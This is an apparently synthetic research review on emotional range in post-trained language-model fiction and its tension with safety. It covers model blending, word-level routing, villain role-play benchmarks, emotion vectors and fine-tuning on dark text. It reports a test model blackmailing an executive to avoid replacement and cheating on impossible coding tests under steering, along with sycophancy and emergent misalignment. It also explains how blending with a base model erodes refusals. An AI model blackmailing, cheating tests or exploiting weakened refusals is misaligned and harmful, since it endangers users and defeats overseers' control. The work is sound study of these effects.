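The main experiments on DivPO, CrPO, DivLM, summaries and ResistClient did not measure whether the models still refused harmful requests or accepted dark but harmless ones. Ismayilzada and colleagues did notice that CrPO models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that didn't ask for them, but they give no rate and don't say whether ordinary DPO on the same data had the same effect. MuCE includes tests of "malevolent creativity", in which people think up harmful ideas, so the toxic answers may have come from those examples rather than from the reward for variety.

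## Blending an aligned model with its base model

Training for diversity can reward only emotions that a model still expresses. Olmo's assistant writes little conflict, but its base model writes plenty. Blending the two lets the base model supply variety while the aligned model keeps the text readable and on task. This needs no further training, but it requires access to both models.

### Four ways to blend two models

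Someone who has both models can combine them at four points:

- Whole outputs: a program picks one of the models for each story, and that model writes all of it.
- Next-token probabilities: at every token, the software averages the two models' probabilities and draws from the average.
- Log-probabilities: at every token, the software averages the logarithms of the probabilities, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.
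- Weights: the software averages the numbers inside the two networks, which produces a single new model.

The second and third methods treat rare words very differently, although they sound alike. The table shows invented probabilities, in percent, for the word after "She put down the phone and", with the two models weighted equally.

| Next word | Base | Aligned | Averaged probabilities | Averaged log-probabilities |
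|---|---|---|---|---|
| screamed | 40 | 1 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| sighed | 30 | 60 | 45.0 | 54.6 |
| smiled | 20 | 38.9 | 29.5 | 35.9 |
| a word that makes no sense | 10 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.3 |

Averaging the two models' probabilities allows a word to be likely if either model gives it a high probability. This brings screams back strongly, but it also brings back half of the base model's nonsense. Averaging log-probabilities keeps a word rare if either model gives it a very low probability, which removes most of the nonsense but also most of the screams.

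Averaging the two models' next-token probabilities has the same effect as tossing a coin before each token to decide which model writes it, so a single story switches between models hundreds of times. Choosing between whole stories, each written by one model, keeps each story in a single voice, but the base model's stories remain just as unreliable.

### Why interpolating log-probabilities weakens refusals

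The effect of averaging log-probabilities is easiest to see for whole answers. Let λ be the aligned model's share and π_ref the reference model from which its preference training started. The blend is

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1−λ) · π_aligned(y | x)^λ

In the exact RLHF solution, π_aligned is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Substituting this makes the two powers of π_ref add up to 1, which leaves

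π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(λr(x, y)/β)

The blend is therefore the model that training would have produced with the reward multiplied by λ, or equivalently with a KL penalty of β/λ instead of β. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* and used it to try different penalty strengths without retraining.

Unlike a higher temperature, this kind of blend can undo displacement. In the earlier example of four stories, training cut the angry story's probability from 15% to 0.9%. An aligned share of 0.5 raises it to 3.9%, a share of 0.25 raises it to 7.8%, and a share of 0 restores all four stories to their original probabilities. A higher temperature would push the four stories toward equal probabilities.

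But the reward r covers everything that preference training taught, including refusals, so any value of λ that weakens the penalty on anger also weakens refusals. Suppose the reference model writes an angry story 40% of the time and the aligned model 4%. Suppose also that the reference model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and the aligned model 99%. If we treat each alternative as a single answer, a half-and-half blend writes the angry story 14% of the time and refuses the harmful request only 77% of the time.

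Liu and colleagues show refusals weakening as the aligned share falls in Zephyr-7B, a small open assistant, when a user asks how to make a fake credit card. With an aligned share of 1, the model strongly advises against it. At 1/6, it gives a disclaimer that it doesn't condone crime, followed by a general overview. At 0, it gives the steps. This one illustrative prompt doesn't show how quickly refusals fade in general.

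The proof applies to whole answers, but the software has to interpolate one token at a time. In the paper's experiments, this approximation behaved much like models retrained with the matching penalty.

The choice of reference model matters more for emotion. The proof uses the SFT model as the reference, so even an aligned share of 0 would only return Olmo to its SFT checkpoint, which had already lost most of its conflict. A base model can also be the reference, but the difference between the two models then includes the instruction-following learned during SFT, so blending weakens that too.

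### Blending weights or using an earlier checkpoint

Interpolating log-probabilities doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, because both models have to run. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) suggests two ways around this: retraining at the strength that worked best, or training one model to imitate the blend. Averaging the weights is cheaper still:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_aligned

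θ stands for all the weights in a network. The averaged model runs as fast as a single model, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed worse than combining the two models' outputs. There is also no simple formula for how averaging the weights changes the probability of a given story.

Averaging the weights of an aligned model and its base model can restore some of what post-training removes. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. It measured accuracy on five benchmarks, including IFEval, and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes the result as a "sweet spot" where the blend is often more accurate than either original model and recovers much of the calibration lost in post-training. The overconfidence that post-training causes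 is related to the narrowing in models' stories, but neither paper studies emotion or fiction.

An equal blend can also restore some abilities more than others. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a model that had become worse at finding answers in a passage after training with a judge model's scores. Averaging its weights equally with those of its parent recovered 41% of the loss overall, but 66% on an English test and only 21% on one of the Indian-language tests. Surprise and anger could likewise return at different rates. In DivLM, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos added back only part of the instruction-tuned weights, and adding back more raised quality but lowered diversity.

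A simpler option than blending is to use an earlier post-training checkpoint, which needs no second model or arithmetic but is possible only if the developer has released the checkpoint. For Olmo, as the distance figures showed, going back to the SFT checkpoint would bring the fiction closer to human writing but restore little anger. In Li and colleagues' *New Yorker* continuations, that checkpoint's style also varied more across stories, 84% as much as in human writing compared with 52% for the finished assistant. It followed the length instruction about as well, averaging 94% of the target length compared with the assistant's 90%.

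### How much of the base model would match human fiction

Li and colleagues' *New Yorker* table makes it possible to estimate how much of the base model a blend would need. If a program takes a share w of its stories from the base model and the rest from the finished assistant, each emotion family's share in the blend is a weighted average of its shares in the two models. The w that matches human text is

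w = (human − assistant) / (base − assistant)

For conflict, this gives (20.0 − 7.7) / (46.7 − 7.7), or 0.32. The table lists the result for each family and the percentages that a blend with 35% base stories would produce.

| Family | Human | Base share needed | Blend at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 0.32 | 21.4 |
| Surprise–curiosity | 21.0 | 0.41 | 19.8 |
| Threat/anxiety | 8.0 | 0.28 | 7.4 |
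| Sadness/loss | 8.6 | 0.26 | 7.8 |
| Warmth/affiliation | 6.4 | none | 4.2 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 0.51 | 33.9 |
| Other | 7.3 | 0.04 | 5.6 |

No blending share reaches the human level of warmth, because both models write less of it than human authors do, and the base model writes the least. Still, a share of 0.35 reduces the total variation distance to human text from about 21 points to about 6.5. Any share from 0.30 to 0.40 keeps the distance below 7 points, so the exact value hardly matters. The SFT checkpoint alone is 12 points from human text.

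Blending may be less effective than it looks from these numbers. They describe a pool of whole stories, and a pool can match human totals even when its individual stories don't, as with the fifty joyful and fifty grim stories described earlier. Conflict and surprise–curiosity together make up 79% of sentences in the base model's continuations and 21% in the assistant's. Drawing 35% of the stories from the base model gives 41%, the same as the human figure. But in every 100 stories, a reader would get about 35 overwrought ones and 65 flat ones, perhaps with few in between.

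The base model's *New Yorker* continuations are also much shorter than the assistant's, averaging 12 sentences rather than 43. The calculation works if every story counts equally. If a researcher pooled all the sentences instead, about two-thirds of the stories would have to come from the base model to supply 35% of the sentences.

The result also depends on the base model's very high share of conflict, which its long sentences probably inflate. In *Tell Me a Story*, where its sentences are shorter, the base model writes only slightly more conflict than people do, and matching the human share would take 84% base stories. On StoryStar, it writes slightly less conflict than people, so no blend would match the human share. The figure of about one-third base stories is therefore specific to one magazine's fiction and one way of prompting the base model.

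The calculation also doesn't apply to the other kinds of blend. When two models write one story together, each continues from the other's words, so the story's emotions aren't necessarily an average of what each model would have written alone.

### Switching models from word to word

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, tested a more selective way to share the writing. Their method, BACo, gives each word to one of the two models, with the base model writing mainly where many continuations are possible. It works as follows:

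1. The aligned model writes the first token, because early tokens strongly influence everything that follows.
2. Whenever a word is complete, a set of rules called a *router* decides which model writes the next one.
3. The software draws the next token from the chosen model's probabilities. The models switch only between words, so neither has to finish a word that the other began.
4. The text ends only when the aligned model's most likely next token is the end marker. If the base model tries to stop earlier, the software draws another token.

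The best router checks two things. If the next token looks like punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it. Otherwise, the router looks at the base model's most likely token. If its probability is below a threshold γ, the base model writes the next word, and if not, the aligned model does. At γ = 0 the aligned model writes everything, and a higher γ gives the base model more of the text. (An appendix states the combined rule differently, so that either check alone can select the base model, but γ would then matter only at punctuation.)

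Suppose, as an invented example, that γ is 0.5 and the base model gives "phone" a 90% probability after "She put down the". This is above γ, so the aligned model writes the next word. After "She put down the phone and", the base model's top word is "screamed" at 40%, which is below γ, so the base model writes the next word. It uses its own probabilities, so the aligned model's 1% probability for "screamed" has no effect. BACo can therefore bring back words that post-training made unlikely.

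The aligned model may still undo the effect, for example by following "screamed" with "into a pillow, then laughed at herself". Wang and colleagues found that the base model contributes most at the start of a text and less as it goes on. In a story, the base model might therefore write the start of a quarrel and the aligned model its resolution.

Other routers use the base model's entropy instead of its top probability, or give function words such as "and" and "if" to the aligned model. One router chooses at random, which is nearly the same as averaging next-token probabilities.

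### What the collaboration gained

The main experiments paired Llama-3-8B with its instruction-tuned version. On a set of user requests, the base model gave about 8.1 distinct answers out of 10, compared with 2.6 for the aligned model. However, a reward model scored the base model's answers at 1.3 on average, compared with 7.6 for the aligned model's.

Wang and colleagues tested BACo on short open-ended requests from NoveltyBench, real user conversations from WildChat, and a creative-writing task that involved developing and ending a film plot. They paired each of 11 diversity measures with two quality measures, and varied each method's settings to plot a curve of the trade-off between quality and diversity. *Coverage* is the area under that curve, and higher is better. *Dominance* is the share of the best available trade-offs that come from a given method.

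| Task | Measure | Aligned model at various temperatures | BACo |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | Coverage | 0.200 | 0.474 |
| | Dominance | 28.6% | 39.9% |
| WildChat | Coverage | 0.165 | 0.463 |
| | Dominance | 44.1% | 38.0% |
| Creative writing | Coverage | 0.194 | 0.271 |
| | Dominance | 44.4% | 20.3% |

BACo has better coverage on all three tasks, but its lead is smallest in creative writing, where the aligned model supplies more than twice as many of the best trade-offs. That advantage is partly misleading, because a very high temperature produces long, poor texts with many different words, but the aligned model still leads on measures of meaning alone, by 41.2% to 24.2%. Nudging, an older method in which the base model writes and the aligned model contributes occasionally, also has slightly better coverage of meaning there than BACo (0.194 against 0.174). The paper's statement that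 BACo outperforms all the baselines on this task is true only of overall and word-level coverage.

The extra variety seems to come from the base model. Replacing the base model with a second aligned model, while keeping the same router, cut coverage on NoveltyBench from 0.474 to 0.014. The choice of router made much less difference, since random switching still scored 0.451. But random switching did worse on measures of meaning, and much of its variety was in the wording.

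With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers matched BACo's average quality to that of min-p sampling and measured how similar repeated answers were. 15% of BACo's results fell in the clearly different range, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p.

Human judges also preferred BACo, but there were only four of them, all computer science students. They compared sets of three answers to 20 prompts from each of NoveltyBench and WildChat. They chose BACo's set as more diverse 79% of the time on NoveltyBench and 64% on WildChat, although they agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.27). They rated its quality higher too, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on NoveltyBench and 3.83 against 3.44 on WildChat.

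The aligned model in this test was not running at its normal settings, because the researchers tuned both methods to get similar scores from a reward model. In the printed example, the aligned model used a temperature of 1.45, and two of its three answers break down into gibberish. The study therefore shows that people prefer BACo to raising the assistant's temperature this way, but not that BACo writes better than the same assistant at an ordinary temperature.

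### Whether the emotions changed

BACo's creative-writing test includes one measure related to emotion. A language model scored sentences from each story for arousal, from calm to excited, and the researchers fitted a curve to the scores to show how arousal rises and falls. They compared the curves of different stories written from the same opening. At comparable quality, the curves of BACo's stories differed from one another substantially more than those of the aligned model's stories.

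This is better evidence for emotional range than a measure of plot or wording, because post-training makes fiction calmer. But arousal doesn't identify an emotion. A furious argument and a joyful reunion can have the same arousal curve, and two equally angry stories can have different curves if the anger peaks at different points. The study didn't measure anger, fear, grief or mixed emotion, or compare the stories' arousal with that of human-written stories.

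The printed examples show little negative emotion. In one, a 74-year-old woman in Corfu asks for an email inviting her 76-year-old boyfriend in Munich to visit more often. BACo's three emails use different names and details, but all are affectionate. In one she admits to feeling "a bit lonely", but she never sounds hurt that he comes so seldom, and she never teases him about it.

In another example, the user asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The aligned model writes about a happy walk through wildflowers. At γ = 0.1, the girl hugs her dog under the stars. With the base model alone, a girl called Mary plays ball with her dog Spot in the park. This last version has the least emotion, so a larger share of the base model made the story plainer. The prompt is gentle, and the researchers used the most likely token at each step, which hides much of a base model's variety.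 Still, a base model doesn't write conflict by default. Olmo's base model wrote it when continuing *New Yorker* stories, which already contained a good deal of conflict.

### Instructions, refusals and practical limits

Blending may also affect how well the model follows instructions. In that example, not counting the introductory line, the stories have the requested five sentences at γ = 0, 0.1 and 0.3, but four, three and four sentences at γ = 0.6, 0.9 and 1.

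Wang and colleagues tested instruction-following on IFEval. BACo's answers were more diverse than the aligned model's when the two followed instructions equally well. On school mathematics problems, BACo could get at least one of ten answers right 90% of the time with more varied solutions than the aligned model's. But the researchers again adjusted the aligned model's temperature to make the comparison, so these results show that BACo is a better way to gain diversity than raising the temperature, not that the extra diversity doesn't reduce accuracy.

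The study does not test refusals or harmless requests for dark content. It acknowledges that more diversity might amplify harmful output and recommends using BACo with a content filter. The design gives some reason for concern because the base model contributes most near the start of an answer, where an assistant usually refuses. The aligned model always writes the first token, but if that token is "I", the base model could continue with either "can" or "can't".

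A single badly chosen word can redirect the whole answer. In one published example, a user asked for a joke and the text began "Here's one for ya." The router then switched models, and the text ended without a joke. Such early endings became more common as the base model's share grew, but a program can easily detect them by length and try again. Drift into another kind of text is harder to detect. When asked to name one reputed job, the base model on its own sometimes turned the request into an English worksheet, with marks for each question. Having the aligned model choose punctuation and formatting probably helps prevent this, since new exercises often begin at a line break.

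Running two models also takes more time and memory. On the same hardware, BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer and used 29.2 GiB of memory, compared with 9.8 seconds and 15.1 GiB for the aligned model alone. The researchers hadn't optimized BACo for speed, but it was still much faster than having the model write its answers one after another in a single conversation, which took 90.5 seconds.

Lack of access is the bigger obstacle for most users of the leading closed assistants. The developers don't offer public base models, so outsiders can't average the weights or interpolate the log-probabilities. Users could still mix in whole stories from an open base model of another family, since this requires only the finished texts, but someone would have to read the base model's stories and discard the bad ones.

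## Whether negative emotion can be separated from unsafe behavior

Blending an assistant with its base model weakens refusals along with the penalty on anger. Verbalized sampling hardly changes refusals, so not every remedy has this side effect. Whether a model must become less safe to write darker prose depends largely on whose emotion the prose expresses and who receives it.

### Whose emotion it is

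Emotion can appear in a model's output in three ways. *Depicted* emotion belongs to someone in a text that the model writes for a user, such as a narrator or the person who will sign a letter. *Played* emotion belongs to a character the model plays in a live conversation. *Own-voice* emotion is emotion the assistant expresses when it speaks to the user as itself.

| Request | Kind of emotion | What would make the answer unsafe |
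|---|---|---|
| A furious complaint letter | Depicted | A threat against an employee, or a false accusation |
| A story told by a despairing narrator | Depicted | A usable suicide method, or encouragement for a reader at risk |
| A cruel villain | Depicted in a story, played in a role-play | Working instructions for a crime, or manipulation of the real user |
| A reply to a person in distress | Own-voice | Hostility, shared hopelessness, or cheerfulness that brushes the problem aside |

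Anger and danger are easy to tell apart in the letter. A page of fury about a lost suitcase harms nobody. One calm sentence about where the baggage clerk lives and when she leaves for work is a threat, but a filter for angry language would miss it and flag the complaint instead.

The danger of a story with a despairing narrator depends on its details and its reader. A story that suits a novelist could be dangerous for someone who told the assistant an hour earlier that they wanted to die.

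Negative emotion is hardest to separate from unsafe behavior when the model plays a villain. A villain in a story who lies to a detective deceives only another character, but in a role-play the user may be playing the detective. If the model, in character as the villain, exploits the user's actual loneliness to keep them talking, it does the user real harm.

### The argument that safety training must suppress dark writing

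The argument has three premises:

1. Developers must make threats, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm rare in a model's output.
2. Dark fiction uses much of the same language, and the same machinery inside the model, as those harmful outputs.
3. Training that makes the harmful outputs rare therefore makes dark fiction rare or weak too.

If all three hold, a safe model will always be poor at anger, despair and malice.

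The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is truer of some emotions than others. A villain's speech to a victim may match real abuse word for word, but a widow's grief at a funeral doesn't resemble anything a developer needs to prevent.

The third premise is the weakest. A model's output depends on the whole prompt, so training can discourage a sentence in one setting without discouraging it in another. Developers who test with XSTest already expect models to draw such distinctions.

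The Olmo results also fit the argument badly. If safety training suppressed dark writing in general, sadness and fear should have fallen along with conflict, but surprise and curiosity, which aren't dark, fell instead.

### How well models play villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can play immoral characters. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. In each prompt, they told the model it was an expert actor, described the character and scene, and had it continue from there.

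A judge model listed everything in the performance that didn't fit the character's traits and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score for *fidelity*, or how well the performance matched the character, was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

D is the sum of the ratings, D_m is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a longer dialogue.

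| Level | Characters | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good people | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put themselves first but may wish nobody harm | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Most of the fall came between flawed people and egoists, with less between egoists and villains. The pattern was the same whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character. Letting models reason before answering didn't help.

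Among villains, the traits with the highest average penalties included hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). Cruel had a lower average penalty of 3.33. In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. In the original story, she tries to seduce him by taking the shapes of other women. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match in which she calls him an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, the model that played villains best, wrote a quiet contest of smiles and provocations, and lost half as many points.

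Claude's version has plenty of anger but lacks deceit. Playing a villain badly is therefore a different problem from writing too little conflict, and a remedy that only added anger would make this scene worse.

### A real conflict or poorly targeted training

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they suggest penalizes deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression. But they didn't test any base models, so this is an inference. Manipulative characters may also be harder to write because each line has to serve a hidden purpose, and a base model might fail at that too.

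The trait scores aren't clear evidence that safety training is the cause either. No safety rule discourages loyalty, yet the penalty for loyalty among moral paragons was 3.43 points, larger than the penalty for cruelty among villains. For the 23 loyal villains, the loyalty penalty was larger still, at 3.74 points.

The model rankings are also mixed evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18 in the villain ranking despite placing near the top as a general chatbot, which the researchers attribute to strong safety alignment. But they rely on the Claude models' reputation and don't measure how strictly each developer trained its models. The two models ranked below it were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which they don't describe as especially cautious.

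The differences between assistants suggest that the conflict is avoidable. GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 for villains and Qwen3-Max 2.33, a gap slightly larger than the average drop in score from moral paragons to villains. An assistant can evidently play villains much better than its competitors and still be a good assistant. This favors poor targeting as the explanation, though GLM-4.6 might also comply with more harmful requests. Researchers would need villain scores and refusal rates for the same models before and after safety training to settle the question.

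Safety training can also target the assistant's own character instead of everything it writes. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes training a model to disagree with statements that express bad traits. This gave a better balance of safety and general ability than training it to agree with statements of good traits. The researchers suggest that disagreement suppresses something narrower inside the model, but stress that this is only an interpretation. The method doesn't require penalizing a villain's lines, so a model trained this way would be a good candidate for testing on Moral RolePlay.

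### When cheerfulness does the harm

When the assistant speaks as itself, positive emotion can be unsafe. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2025) studies replies that try to be supportive but don't match the person's distress. It distinguishes *dismissive* replies, which treat the person as overreacting, *minimizing* replies, which offer generic advice, and *unrealistic* replies. An unrealistic reply to someone who feels hopeless after failing a test three times is that self-belief will magically fix everything.

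The researchers compared the top-rated human reply to each of 745 Reddit posts with a reply from a small Llama model. For severe concerns, such as grief and anxiety, 15.4% of the model's replies were dismissive, compared with 7.0% of the human ones, and 33.0% minimized the concern, compared with 26.8%. For milder problems, 56.8% of the human replies minimized the concern, compared with 19.4% of the model's.

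Raters who didn't know the source of each reply found the model's more comforting for 65.8% of the mild problems, but preferred the human reply for about half of the severe ones. These results call for caution because the model had only 1 billion parameters and annotators agreed much less about severe cases (a kappa of 0.31) than mild ones (0.88). The percentages for severe cases also don't add up, since the paper gives 20% of the model's replies as free of all three faults, but the faults together account for only 49%.

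Almajed and ALdayel fine-tuned two larger models on either emotionally strong or emotionally flat replies to people seeking support. Training on the strong replies led to more minimizing and fewer replies with none of the faults than training on the flat ones. An error-prone classifier labeled the faults, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

An assistant can also fail by becoming distressed. In *Gemma Needs Help*, researchers repeatedly told models that their answers to impossible puzzles were wrong. By the eighth turn, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model expressed strong frustration or despair in over 70% of conversations. Reassuring it in the prompt helped only partly. Preference training on 280 pairs of calm and distressed answers cut such replies from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, with no loss on benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and emotion. Developers can therefore target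 the distress a model expresses in its own voice with very little data. But the training also reduced internal signs of negative emotion, which could matter for fiction if the same signals help the model write unhappy characters.

An assistant should by default be emotionally restrained when it speaks for itself to someone who is upset, especially when a life may be at risk. A good reply to a grieving person can warmly acknowledge the loss and ask about it without looking for a silver lining or joining in the despair. If the same person then wants help with a bitter poem about the funeral, the poem should be bitter, because the feeling in it is theirs.

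### Emotions inside a Claude model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. As the model processed these stories, they recorded its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute for each token. For each emotion, they averaged the activations, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appear in neutral text. This gave them an *emotion vector*, a direction in the activations that corresponds to an emotion such as desperation.

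The researchers compared the base model with its post-trained version at the point just before the assistant replies. Post-training raised activation for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad, and lowered it for playful, exuberant, enthusiastic, spiteful and obstinate. The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. This shift resembles the change in Olmo's fiction, which lost anger but kept sadness. However, the researchers tested how the assistant would respond as itself, not how it would write a character.

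To test whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers *steered* the model by adding a vector to its activations as it worked. In one test, the model played an email assistant called Alex and learned that a new system would replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was having an affair. The table shows how often the model blackmailed Kyle.

| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
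| Toward desperate | 72% |
| Away from calm | 66% |
| Toward calm | 0% |
| Away from desperate | 0% |

The researchers used an early version of the model, because the released one recognized the test too often to blackmail anyone.

Unpleasant emotions didn't all have the same effect. Steering toward either sadness or happiness reduced blackmail, while making the model less nervous increased it. Slight anger raised the rate, but extreme anger lowered it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to bargain with.

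Steering toward pleasant emotions also caused problems. Steering toward happy, loving or calm made the model more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they wanted to hear, while steering away from them made it harsher. The unsteered model politely disagreed with a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters, but with the loving vector it called the paintings a profound gift. Emotional prompts may have a similar effect, since *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) found models more agreeable after joyful or encouraging prompts than after angry or insecure ones.

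In coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from desperation and about 70% when strongly steered toward it. A transcript steered toward desperation could still read as completely calm, so calm prose is poor evidence of safe behavior.

### What this implies for fictional emotion

The same emotion vectors respond to fictional characters, users and the assistant. This supports the argument's second premise, that dark fiction and harmful behavior share internal mechanisms. It might also suggest that a model writing desperate characters will start to behave desperately.

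The experiments don't show that writing a desperate character makes the model behave unsafely. Steering imposed desperation on the assistant's own decisions throughout a task, which is very different from having it write a desperate character and then checking its behavior. The vectors also mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood, although the model can still use emotions from earlier in the text.

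In dialogue, the model represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along nearly unrelated directions. It can therefore represent a user's rage without preparing a furious reply. This separation gives less protection when the model plays a villain, because the villain is then the current speaker. Emotion in role-play is closer to the assistant's own voice than emotion in an angry letter, so developers have more reason to be careful with it.

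Suppressing anger everywhere might make a model less safe. The anger vector was active while Claude considered a request to keep young, low-income players spending on a game with gambling-like features, and also in refusals during training. This doesn't prove that the vector causes refusals. But Sofroniew and colleagues warn that suppressing negative emotion could leave a model worse at responding to alarming situations, or teach it to conceal the emotion.

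Other researchers have reproduced only part of this work. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main dimension of the vectors matched human ratings of pleasantness about as well as in Claude, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83, compared with Claude's 0.81. The match with arousal was weaker than in Claude, at 0.45 or less compared with 0.66, and depended on which model had written the stories. They didn't steer either model, so they didn't test the link between emotion vectors and behavior. The shift toward gloomier emotions after post-training was weak at best in Gemma, so it may not be general.

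### Fine-tuning on hostile and villainous text

Some remedies train a model on darker text, which might weaken its safety. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that friendly text can be the greater risk. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a standard set of empathetic conversations raised its compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 75%. Compliance was 36% after fine-tuning on conversations with blunt, skeptical users.

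They then took ordinary chats and rewrote the users as disagreeable and the assistant as warm and calming. Training on these chats made all four models tested safer and warmer in tone. Rewriting only the users produced much of the safety gain but not the added warmth. Hostility in the training data did not make the models less safe here, presumably because it came from the user and the assistant responded well.

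The refusals may be softer than the scores suggest. In the printed example, a user asks how to torture someone, and the model replies that it isn't sure what this means and would be happy to help if the user explained.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested villainous text itself. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as subtly harmful medical advice, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. They identified internal features that cause this behavior, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many of these documents were about villains, domination and abuse.

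They fine-tuned three models on up to 1,000 of these human-written documents, each paired with a suitable user request. At most 4.6% of the models' answers to test questions were misaligned, and in that case another 32% were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers and far fewer incoherent ones. For one Gemma model, the misalignment rate was 10.4% with these pairs and 4.0% with pairs based on random documents, so the villainous content did have an effect.

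Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs attach a persona the model already knows to the assistant role. This would fit the distinction between depicted and own-voice emotion, but the experiment doesn't isolate that distinction. The text appeared as the assistant's answer in both versions, and the difference could come from the question-and-answer format or GPT's phrasing.

The contrast is also weaker than it looks. At higher learning rates, the human-written documents made many answers incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. At the lowest rate, both Gemma models stayed mostly coherent after training on 500 human-written documents, and under 1% of their answers were misaligned. But training on 1,000 synthetic pairs at the same rate produced only 1 to 2% misaligned answers, a difference of a few answers out of 240.

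This is mildly reassuring for a method like DivLM, which trains on human fiction. Vetter and colleagues chose documents for their villainy and domination, so ordinary stories about angry or grieving people should carry less risk. Developers could reduce the risk further by pairing each dark story with a request for one, so that the model learns to write cruel characters on request without learning to answer other questions cruelly.
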